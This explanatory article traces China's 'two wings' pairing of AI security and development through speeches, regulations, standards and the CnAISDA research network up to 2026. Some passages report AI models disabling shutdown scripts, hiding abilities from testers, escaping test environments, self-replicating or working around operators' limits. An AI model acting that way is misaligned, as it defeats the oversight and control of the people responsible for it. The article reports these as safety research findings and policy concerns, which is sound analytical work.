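# China's "two wings" framing of AI safety and development

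## Where does the "two wings" phrase come from, and what does it claim?

The "two wings" phrase is an official Chinese metaphor that describes security and development as two wings of one body and two driving wheels (一体之两翼、驱动之双轮), meaning that neither should advance without the other. Xi Jinping, China's leader, used it for internet policy in 2014 and 2015. Chinese AI policy later adopted the idea, usually replacing the metaphor with a plainer formula, "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). That formula is among the opening principles of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.

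The idea may restrain AI development or permit it, depending partly on the wording, which changed between 2003 and 2016, and partly on the meaning of a Chinese word that has no single English equivalent.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security, so it covers both freedom from accidental harm and protection from threats, including political ones. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the word does not distinguish the extreme risks English speakers mean by "AI safety" from many other concerns. These include the cybersecurity of AI models and content security, which means keeping AI output within the state's political limits. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

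The ambiguity has practical effects. In December 2024, a group of Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses *anquan* once, where the English version has "AI safety and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) compares the pledge with a standard that China's internet regulator released three months later. The standard lists 31 "main *anquan* risks" for AI developers to guard against. Some match international practice, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list. The article concludes that political security comes first in the official sense of the word. A single standard from a regulator that mainly oversees online content doesn't establish what *anquan* means everywhere, but it does show how broadly the word can be used.

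"Security" is a better translation than "safety" in the speeches that follow, because they are about hackers, surveillance, crime and terrorism rather than AI safety.

### The wording, from 2003 to 2016

The idea predates Xi's leadership. In 2003 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion on information security. Zuo Xiaodong, a writer on cybersecurity policy, quoted its key line, 以安全保发展,在发展中求安全 ("protect development through security, and seek security within development"), in a 2016 commentary carried by Zhejiang Online. The Ministry of Public Security's 2004 plan for a graded system of protection, *关于信息安全等级保护工作的实施意见*, cited the opinion as a mandate to first protect the networks that national security, the economy and social stability depended on. A 2006 strategy adopted the line as a guideline. By Zuo's account,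 that strategy treated security as a matter of weighing cost against risk, and warned against both too much protection and too little.

The image dates from 27 February 2014, when Xi chaired the first meeting of a new Party body, the Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization. In the remarks that Zhejiang Online (2015) later collected, the two wings are cybersecurity and informatization (信息化), the spread of digital technology through the economy and government. Xi said that officials must plan, deploy, advance and implement the two as one. This reads like an instruction for one committee to manage two portfolios together. He then said more broadly that security and development should move forward abreast (齐头并进), with security protecting development and development promoting security.

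"Development promotes security" (以发展促安全) goes further than the 2003 line. Zuo credited the change to a 2016 strategy outline, although Xi had used the new wording two years earlier. Zuo explained that seeking security *within* development means solving security problems while developing, instead of trying to stay safe by not developing. Promoting security *through* development also requires growth to supply the material means of protection. He linked this to Xi's view that only a rich country can have a strong army and only a strong army can defend the country.

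On 16 December 2015, Xi opened the second World Internet Conference in Wuzhen with a speech to an audience that included Pakistan's president and Russia's prime minister. He applied the image to security and development themselves. In the Chinese text, *在第二届世界互联网大会开幕式上的讲话* (Xi, 2015), he then called security the guarantee (保障) of development, and development the purpose (目的) of security. The passage is part of a proposal on cybersecurity and comes just before appeals against online surveillance, cyberattacks and an arms race in cyberspace.

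The familiar English version, "the two wings of a bird or the two wheels of a cart", comes from China's Foreign Ministry and appears in Xi's *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015). The Chinese mentions neither a bird nor a cart. The English translation of an official handbook, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *General Secretary Xi Jinping’s Introduction to Important Ideology Regarding China* (2023), has a more literal rendering, "a single body with two wings, the two wheels of a single drive". The meaning differs slightly, because the wheels in the Chinese phrase do the driving, whereas a cart's wheels turn because something pulls the cart. Taken literally, the Chinese phrase means that security helps to move the country forward as well as keeping it steady.

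The translators added the bird and the cart, which brought the phrase closer to a much older one. In *Essentials of Meditation*, the Buddhist monk Zhiyi (538–597) compared the two parts of meditation, calming the mind and gaining insight, to the two wheels of a cart or the two wings of a bird (如车之双轮鸟之两翼). He warned that absorption without wisdom makes a person deluded, and that wisdom without absorption makes a person deranged. The resemblance shows that the paired image has a long history in Chinese, but not that Xi's speechwriters took it from Zhiyi. The two uses also differ in substance, because Zhiyi's calming and insight both serve a further goal, nirvana, while in Xi's 2015 speech one wing is the purpose of the other.

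In his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* on 19 April 2016, four months after Wuzhen, Xi (2016) dropped the wings image and no longer called development the purpose of security. He called security the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security, and said the two "must progress in step". He added that many technologies are "double-edged swords" and that absolute security does not exist, so China should not pursue it regardless of cost. Later in the speech he said earlier internet regulation had often produced a cycle of "chaos once rules are loosened, and death once management stepped in", and asked regulators and companies to find a way out of it together.

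These policy texts all concern information networks and the internet, not AI, so anyone who quotes the 2015 sentence as Xi's view of AI is applying it to a new subject.

### Three claims in one image

People who quote the phrase tend to conflate three ideas, which the texts support to different degrees. The first is that security and development each fail without the other. The second is that both must advance at the same time. The third is that security exists for the sake of development.

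| Text | Mutual need | Simultaneity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 opinion | Security protects development | Implied: seek security "within" development | Absent |
| February 2014 | Each supports the other | Explicit: "abreast" (齐头并进) | Absent |
| December 2015 | Security guarantees development | Implied by the image | Explicit: development is the purpose (目的) |
| April 2016 | Precondition and guarantee | Explicit: "in step" (同步推进) | Absent |

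Mutual need is the weakest of these ideas because it still allows one thing to be done first. A house needs both foundations and a roof, but the foundations come first. Simultaneity doesn't allow that order, so a country that builds now and leaves security for later has broken the rule, even if it fully intends to return to security. Purpose ranks one above the other, which the image doesn't support, since neither wing of a bird exists for the sake of the other. Xi added the idea of purpose in a separate sentence in 2015.

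If development is the purpose of security, then security measures that prevent more development than they protect would seem to defeat their own purpose. This reading most favours building quickly, but two details in the speeches count against treating it as a settled ranking of development above security.

In December 2015 the wording was that security guarantees development. By April 2016 it was that development guarantees security and that security is the precondition for development, which if anything suggests that security comes first. Speechwriters working from a fixed order of priority are unlikely to have swapped the terms within four months, so both versions more probably mean that security and development depend on each other.

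The Wuzhen speech also applies this pattern to a different pair. Xi said there that freedom is the purpose of order and order is the guarantee of freedom, using the same two Chinese nouns (目的 and 保障) in the same roles. He then called for both a good online order under the law and respect for users' right to express themselves. Few people would conclude from this that freedom takes priority over order whenever the two conflict on the Chinese internet, so calling something the purpose in this style of speech is little evidence of which side takes priority.

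Wang Xiujun, a deputy head of the state internet office, made a more forceful case for development the same afternoon at the conference's cybersecurity forum. According to a report by Yuan, a journalist with the website of the state broadcaster CCTV, Wang called the development of cyberspace the foundation of security and said that not developing is the greatest insecurity (不发展是最大的不安全). Xi had presented security as serving development, whereas Wang presented development as a means to security. In practice, both arguments support continued development.

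Wang's remark is somewhat narrower in context. It came under the first of four lessons from China's experience, that a country should maintain cybersecurity in an open environment, after a reminder that opening to the world is basic national policy. Wang was arguing against isolation, not against caution about a dangerous technology. Sheehan calls the phrase a long-standing Party expression and reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers also often invoke it when they discuss AI, where it helps keep catching up with the United States a top priority.

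### Coordinating development and security

The image is now part of a broader Party doctrine, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The verb *tongchou* means to plan several things as parts of one whole. Officials are therefore supposed to consider growth and security in the same decision, but the doctrine doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Xinhua's *习近平对网络安全和信息化工作作出重要指示*, on the instructions Xi sent to a national conference on internet work in July 2023, lists the doctrine among the standing principles of the field. Party control of the internet is first on the list, and the item right after the doctrine is the demand for "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting and supportive content.

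The 2023 handbook by the Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator, has the fullest explanation of how these statements relate. The agency placed the 2014 wings sentence and the 2016 "in step" sentence together under the heading of coordination, and concluded from them that development and security need equal emphasis. This agency, at least, thus treats the image, the plainer formula and the doctrine as expressing the same idea.

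The agency then argued against two mistakes. The first was that some people pursue development but neglect security, or build systems but fail to protect them. It complained in particular of local governments and departments that spend eagerly on digital projects and pay little attention to the risks, and warned that faster informatization can bring greater danger. The second mistake was to refuse development because of security problems, which it said China must never do. It repeated that failure to develop is the greatest insecurity. It argued that security problems arise in the course of informatization and that only further development can solve them, so a country that stopped developing would lose even the security it already had.

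The case for pairing security with development is strongest when the danger is dependence on foreign technology, which is part of what Chinese leaders mean by insecurity. In the 2016 speech Xi called foreign control of core technology China's "greatest 'hidden danger'", and compared an internet company that relies on foreign components to a house on someone else's foundations. Developing a domestic chip reduces that dependence, so it is also a security measure. The argument is much weaker for hazards that the technology itself creates. A home-grown system can fail, or help a criminal, as easily as an imported one, and building more of it does not by itself make it safer.

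### An untested model

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model more capable than any on the market. Its servers are ready and customers are waiting, but nobody has tested whether the model would help an intruder write attack code, or whether it would work around the limits its operators set. Under the two-wings idea, what should the company do?

The framing rules out both extremes. If the company releases the model and postpones the tests to some later year, it makes the mistake the handbook blamed local officials for and breaks the rule that security and development advance in step. If the company shelves the model permanently, or the government permanently bans all work on such models, that violates the instruction never to refuse development on security grounds.

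The company's real options lie between these. It could hold the model back for three months of testing, or offer it to a small group of customers while the tests run. Someone who wants the delay can cite Xi's 2016 statement that security is the precondition of development. A colleague who wants to release now can cite the same speech against pursuing absolute security at any cost, along with the handbook's view that security problems are solved in the course of development. Both would be quoting accurately. The phrase "in step" doesn't settle the disagreement either, because it doesn't specify a timescale. A three-month pause looks like a halt if progress is measured in weeks, but it can fit within steady progress measured over years.

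To decide whether to release the model, the company would need to know how much risk is too much and whether a missing test result counts for or against release. Xi didn't address either question in these sentences. The answers would have to come from a law, a technical standard, or an official with the power to hold the model back.

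## How did the idea enter Chinese AI policy, and what has it required?

China's rules for generative AI adopted the two-wings idea in July 2023, though without the metaphor. The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a strict draft in April, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, took effect on 15 August. Its Article 3 commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, which the draft did not. Article 3 only describes how the state will regulate. Other articles set out companies' duties, several of which became lighter between April and July.

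### From the April draft to the July rules

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | The same, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
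| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Review before launch | Security assessment and algorithm filing for every public service | Both, for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society |
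| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fine; other laws apply, and regulators can warn a provider or suspend its service |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold core socialist values |

No company could have complied with the April wording on accuracy, which required providers to guarantee true output. Language models generate text by statistical prediction and sometimes state falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, reported in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that the language models it tested hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs. A provider can take "effective measures" even if its model still makes mistakes.

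The political duties hardly changed. Both versions ban output that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. The regulator therefore relaxed the demands that would have kept products off the market, but not those on content security.

The formula and the lighter duties appeared together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. A change in who issued the rules may explain both. The internet regulator issued the April draft alone, but seven bodies signed the July rules, including the industry and science ministries and China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). Agencies responsible for promoting growth had reason to want both the lighter duties and a formula that justified them.

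For the most capable models, the exemption in the first row may matter most. A company that trains a powerful system and uses it only in-house falls outside the Measures, however dangerous the system is. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, a 2025 article in *Science* presented the focus on public services, with exemptions for research and for open-sourcing models, as a strength that helps innovation. The article, by Chinese legal and industry experts including the lead drafters of two model AI laws, also acknowledged that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with frontier models.

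### Initiatives, speeches and plans, 2023–2025

In October 2023, three months after the Measures, Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which proposes that all countries "put equal emphasis on development and security". It also proposes that AI systems be tested by level of risk and that developers ensure AI always remains under human control. In the document, China supports open-source AI and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that cut countries off from the AI supply chain. The initiative is a diplomatic proposal and creates no legal duties for governments or companies.

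The next instruction, a domestic one, came in July 2024. The Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of reform for years ahead, and resolved to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The line contains neither the image nor the formula, but it appears in a passage on public safety, near biosecurity, disaster response and the safety of food and medicines. The plenum dealt with generative AI separately, in a passage on managing online content. The Party leadership was thus already treating AI as a possible source of accidents and emergencies as well as of undesirable speech. A plenum decision sets priorities for Party and state bodies, and it affects companies only once a regulator turns it into a rule.

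At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving on a fast road, saying that without control of the brakes, "we can't confidently press the accelerator" (Cao, 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*). The comparison implies that safety comes before development, an order that the "two wings" framing does not imply. This makes it closer to Xi's 2016 statement that security is the precondition of development, though it still treats speed as the goal. Ding also said that China would not join in excessive competition over AI, and warned that a disorderly global race could become a "grey rhino", a danger that people can see and choose to ignore. He was answering questions from the forum's founder, so his remarks are evidence only of how a senior leader explains the policy to foreigners.

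Three months later, the emphasis at home was different. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi talked mostly about winning superiority in AI: basic research, high-end chips, data, computing power, tax policy and talent. He then turned to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster lawmaking and systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The summary includes neither the image nor the formula.

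Chinese policy uses the word "controllable" (可控) in two senses. Xi wanted an "autonomously controllable" base of AI hardware and software, meaning one that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. He also wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable, an aim that domestic chips do not serve.

In September 2025 TC260, the standards committee, followed the call for emergency response with guidelines for handling AI incidents. According to AI Safety in China, they cover content security, data security and cyberattacks. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, with large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks briefly and do not cover loss of control, but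 a company could still use the team and reporting line it built for one kind of incident to handle another.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025), a commentary on the plan, lists "upholding security and controllability" among its four basic principles. The newspaper described hallucinations, deepfakes and models' lack of transparency as "stage-specific challenges" that technical progress will resolve, the same argument as in the internet regulator's handbook. It recommended more testing of models against attacks, as well as training them on "core socialist values". The plan directs ministries and local governments and does not itself impose a licensing requirement on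 AI developers.

The idea entered Chinese law, in substance if not in wording, on 28 October 2025, when China revised its Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research and the supply of data and computing power, and also improves ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article sits in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and concludes that it signals policy but puts no new obligations on developers.

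### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he compares AI to a horse and does not mention wings or wheels. He says China is improving its laws and ethical principles so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". Two weeks later, an NDRC spokesman repeated the horse metaphor and spoke of a "dynamic balance" between development and security, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

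Xi made four main points, with innovation first and risk second. Under innovation he encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Under risk he asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same list as at the Politburo session. He said these should prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he returned to risk and called for constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control". He did not specify a threshold at which a developer should stop or say which body would decide.

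He also asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, without defining either. The terms come from Chinese standards. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published two months later, inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, such as hallucination, poisoned training data, or a model that deceives its testers. Secondary risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including AI escaping human control. The committee put a third group between the two, risks from applying AI, which includes its use in cyberattacks.

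Immediately after his sentence on human control, Xi called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, describe this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and place it in the context of American-led restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. Xi was thus asking for more protection against the dangers of AI and for countries to cite security less often as a reason to withhold it. The two requests are compatible, but only the first is about making AI safer.

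Open-source models are harder to fit into the "two wings" framing. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, spreads the benefits of AI and helps Chinese companies find users abroad, but the developer cannot recall the model afterward. TC260 warns in its framework that others can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. If security and development are to advance together, companies have to test open models before release, because they will be unable to fix much of what they could fix later in a closed model.

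### What followed the speech

The speech was not binding, but officials soon used it. TC260's new framework repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, along with his phrase about human control. The committee warns in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, and asks whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

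The framework uses the plainer formula, then seems to rank both sides first by calling innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). The committee proposes to "actively study" norms on catastrophic risks that could command consensus, which suggests that such norms had not yet been agreed in September 2026. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty under it.

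Wang Zhiwei, of the internet regulator's data and technical support centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needed routine professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

A comprehensive AI law could turn some of this into legal duties. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised to speed up work on one and to create safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Qin (2026), in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, reported the next day that China still had no unified national AI law. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. In return, companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under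 supervision with more room for error. This combination applies the two-wings idea to legislation, but until a text appears, nobody can tell how strict the disclosure duty would be or whether it would cover unreleased models.

Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that China is also drafting an international standard with other countries on managing the risks of generative AI. The article gives deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models as examples of these risks, but not loss of control.

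Human control has meanwhile become a regular item in Xi's talks with Donald Trump. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in China's account of their September 2026 summit, Xi proposed that the two sides continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account covers this in one sentence, after Taiwan, trade, drugs and telecom fraud. According to the same account, Trump listed "superintelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation.

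The American account went further on one point. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account does not mention this agreement. China may well hold that view, but it published only the general commitment, and neither account requires companies to do anything.

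### What the law requires and what companies promise

CAICT describes the Chinese system as built around algorithm filing, security assessment and enforcement campaigns. It advises companies to complete the assessment and filing before they launch a generative AI service, such as a public chatbot. Companies must also label AI-made content, with some labels visible to users and others hidden in the file. But CAICT found that much AI-made material on short-video platforms still had no label, partly because detecting hidden labels is inaccurate and expensive.

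| Subject | Legal duty | Guidance or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Political and other unlawful content | Prevent it, remove it, correct the model and report it | Industry benchmark tests |
| Launch of a public service | Security assessment and algorithm filing, where the service can shape opinion or mobilise people | Wider testing by the company or outside experts |
| AI-made content | Visible and hidden labels | Shared technical methods between platforms |
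| AI incidents | Report unlawful output; general cybersecurity law also applies | TC260's four severity levels, response teams and drills |
| Dangerous capabilities and loss of control | No dedicated test in the 2023 Measures or in Article 20 | TC260's framework and the industry's safety commitments |

Content security and frontier AI risk partly overlap. TC260's incident guidelines classify a model sharing hacking techniques as a content problem, so a company that filters unlawful answers may also make its chatbot less useful to criminals. Filters do much less about a model that deceives its testers or gets around its operators' limits, because the danger there comes from the model's actions rather than its answers to users.

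Companies rely mainly on voluntary commitments for such risks. CAICT and an industry alliance drafted the December 2024 pledge, the *AI Safety Commitments*, which 17 Chinese companies signed. By January 2026 it had 22 signatories. It covers risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research into frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of what they had done. Outsiders can check these accounts, but the companies chose what to publish, and neglecting a commitment does not in itself break the law.

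CAICT's examples suggest that Chinese practice was most developed in testing content security, data security and ethics. For these tests it cites the Chinese alliance's benchmark, but for tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability it cites Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American evaluator METR. Chinese laboratories do study such dangers, though China does not require this research before a model is released. AI Safety in China describes work at Shanghai AI Lab in which more than half of 21 language models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

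The company with the untested model must pass the content review before it can launch a public chatbot in China, and a failure can delay the launch. The 2023 Measures leave the company to judge whether the model would work around its operators' limits. The Measures do not apply if the company keeps the model in-house.

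## What do Chinese safety researchers mean by it, and what did CnAISDA's launch show?

China's leading AI safety researchers belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which has the pairing in its name. It launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study risks from advanced AI and, in some countries, test for them. Its leading figures all want safety and development to go together, but they worry about different dangers.

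### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, lists them as Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID is a surprising member because it sits under the industry ministry and has little connection to AI, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They suggest it may be there to represent development and balance the members concerned with safety.

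China had a practical reason to want an AI safety institute. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. Some Chinese experts attended sessions, but China was not one of the ten founding members, and DigiChina concludes that this was at least partly because it had no institute.

Someone in Paris asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), why China still had no AI safety institute. According to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she replied that China had set up a network instead so that everyone could take part and share knowledge.

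The launch event covered both development and safety. Its theme was progress in AI technology and applications, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a report by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Hu Guodong, who directs an industry ministry laboratory, described AI in farming, business and health care. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, wanted powerful systems to pass safety tests before deployment, as medicines do. Xue Lan, the institute's dean, chaired the event and presented the association as a way to implement China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which contains the "equal emphasis" formula.

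The images of wings and wheels do not appear in the launch report, the published excerpt of the association's founding initiative, or CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), the Chinese account of Fu's remarks. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, the government's envoy to the summit, also used plain words, saying China was willing to work with others to "promote development, safeguard security", according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025).

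### Two languages, two versions

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. Singer and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

That may be so, but the Chinese order is also the order of the official formula, and the English order varies. I-AIIG put development first in the headline of its launch report and safety first in the last paragraph. A year later, I-AIIG (2026) put development first again in a news item on a visit by foreign researchers. If I-AIIG had a strict policy of telling each audience something different, the English order would probably have been more consistent.

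At the launch, the association shared an initiative with six proposals:

1. Build a global framework for AI safety with the United Nations at its centre and an active role for safety institutes.
2. Cooperate against misuse of AI, including by terrorists and organised criminals.
3. Agree on risks and red lines, and prepare for systems that could bring catastrophe or human extinction.
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research.
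5. Develop technical safeguards through research networks and expert panels.
6. Help developing countries to build their own capacity, including platforms for safety testing.

Singer and colleagues reprint the text in both languages, and the two versions differ in places.

| Passage | English | Chinese, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| What countries want to cooperate on | "AI safety and governance" | AI development and safety governance (人工智能发展和安全治理) |
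| False information | "manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | Making and spreading false information (制作与传播虚假信息) |
| Catastrophic or existential risks | "set early warning thresholds" | Give early warning (进行预警) |

The last difference matters most. A threshold is a level that people fix in advance, and a model that reaches it triggers a response even when that is inconvenient. An early warning can rest on someone's judgement at the time. The English text is therefore more demanding than the Chinese, though neither contains a number or names anyone who would set one. Both versions mention existential risk, which goes well beyond the content security that dominates China's binding rules.

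### What the association has done since

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and no sign that it would test models itself. Its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. When the same researchers wrote *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* for AI Frontiers that October, they still found no staff or budget, although an official of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, had by then publicly confirmed the government's backing.

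In the meantime, the association had mainly hosted events. At WAIC in July 2025 it held panels on topics such as risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements. It also reissued the Chinese industry's safety commitments under its own name, with slightly more on frontier AI risk. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek, the best-known signatory of the original version, was missing from the new one.

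In March 2026, CnAISDA's experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists. According to I-AIIG, the visitors presented designs for international agreements on extreme AI risks and ways to check compliance.

On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi's speech at WAIC, the association held a closed-door meeting at the conference on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), participants discussed safety benchmarks, how to assess national AI capability, and a "maturity model" for rating safety capability. The institute wrote that CnAISDA would continue research on evaluating frontier AI and promote safety standards,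 but did not mention staff or a budget.

CnAISDA's members test models under their own names. For example, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. CnAISDA's own public record consists of meetings, statements and commitments.

### What safety is for

Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, gave the launch's clearest interpretation of the pairing. When an audience member asked about differences between countries, he replied that China had always paid attention to balancing security and development when drafting laws. In I-AIIG's paraphrase, he believes the point of security is to create conditions for innovation, "rather than using security as an excuse to sacrifice development".

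This is close to Xi's 2015 statement that development is the purpose of security. Shen also wanted an AI law to include risk management, transparency and remedies for people harmed by AI, so his remark isn't a case against regulation. Clear rules may encourage companies to invest, and testing may increase customers' trust in a product. The difficult case is a safety measure that protects people but slows innovation even in the long run. Shen's remark suggests he would be suspicious of such a measure, but he didn't discuss one.

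People who want much stronger precautions use the same argument. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A Chinese ethics institute's essay, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), defended the letter, arguing that controlling risks is meant "to ensure steady and healthy development of AI", not to hinder it. If "safety serves development" can justify both Shen's caution about security and a six-month halt, it is hard to tell from the phrase alone how much safety a person wants.

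### Which dangers count

Fu divides Chinese concerns about AI into two levels. The first is risk from AI already in use in areas such as finance, health care and the running of cities. Here she points to the government's rules, which try to balance encouraging innovation against reducing risk. The second is risk from future systems, which she links to international cooperation. In her newspaper article on the launch, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she adds geopolitics as a third level. She accuses the United States of trying to block China's technological progress and so "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She also recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, the machines would be more likely to win.

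By this account, American technology restrictions are themselves a safety problem because they make joint control of future AI harder. The argument holds only if the restrictions do more to prevent cooperation than to slow the race, and Fu offers no evidence that they do.

Fu disagreed about open-source models in Paris with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Fu argued that openness carries risks but lets people find and fix weaknesses sooner, and that the secrecy of some large companies' models is more worrying. Bengio objected that criminals and other bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that problems in open models are easier to spot. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* describes the exchange as "testy".

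Fu and Bengio were mostly talking about different hazards. Openness helps outsiders find flaws, which supports Fu, but developers can't repair every copy in circulation. Bengio's objection is therefore strongest for the most dangerous abilities, where a single misuse could do great harm. Fu's position is also in tension with the association's own initiative, which calls for a global ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models".

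Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is far more alarmed than Shen or Fu. Singer and colleagues report that at WAIC in 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species much more powerful than humans and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". At the association's launch he was milder, praising DeepSeek's low-cost innovation and calling for cooperation on the risks. According to I-AIIG, by July 2026 he was dividing frontier risks into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion".

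Yao also works with Bengio, and the two helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In April 2026 the group met in London and warned that attackers with limited skills could acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026).

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has similarly warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He also signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranks this danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

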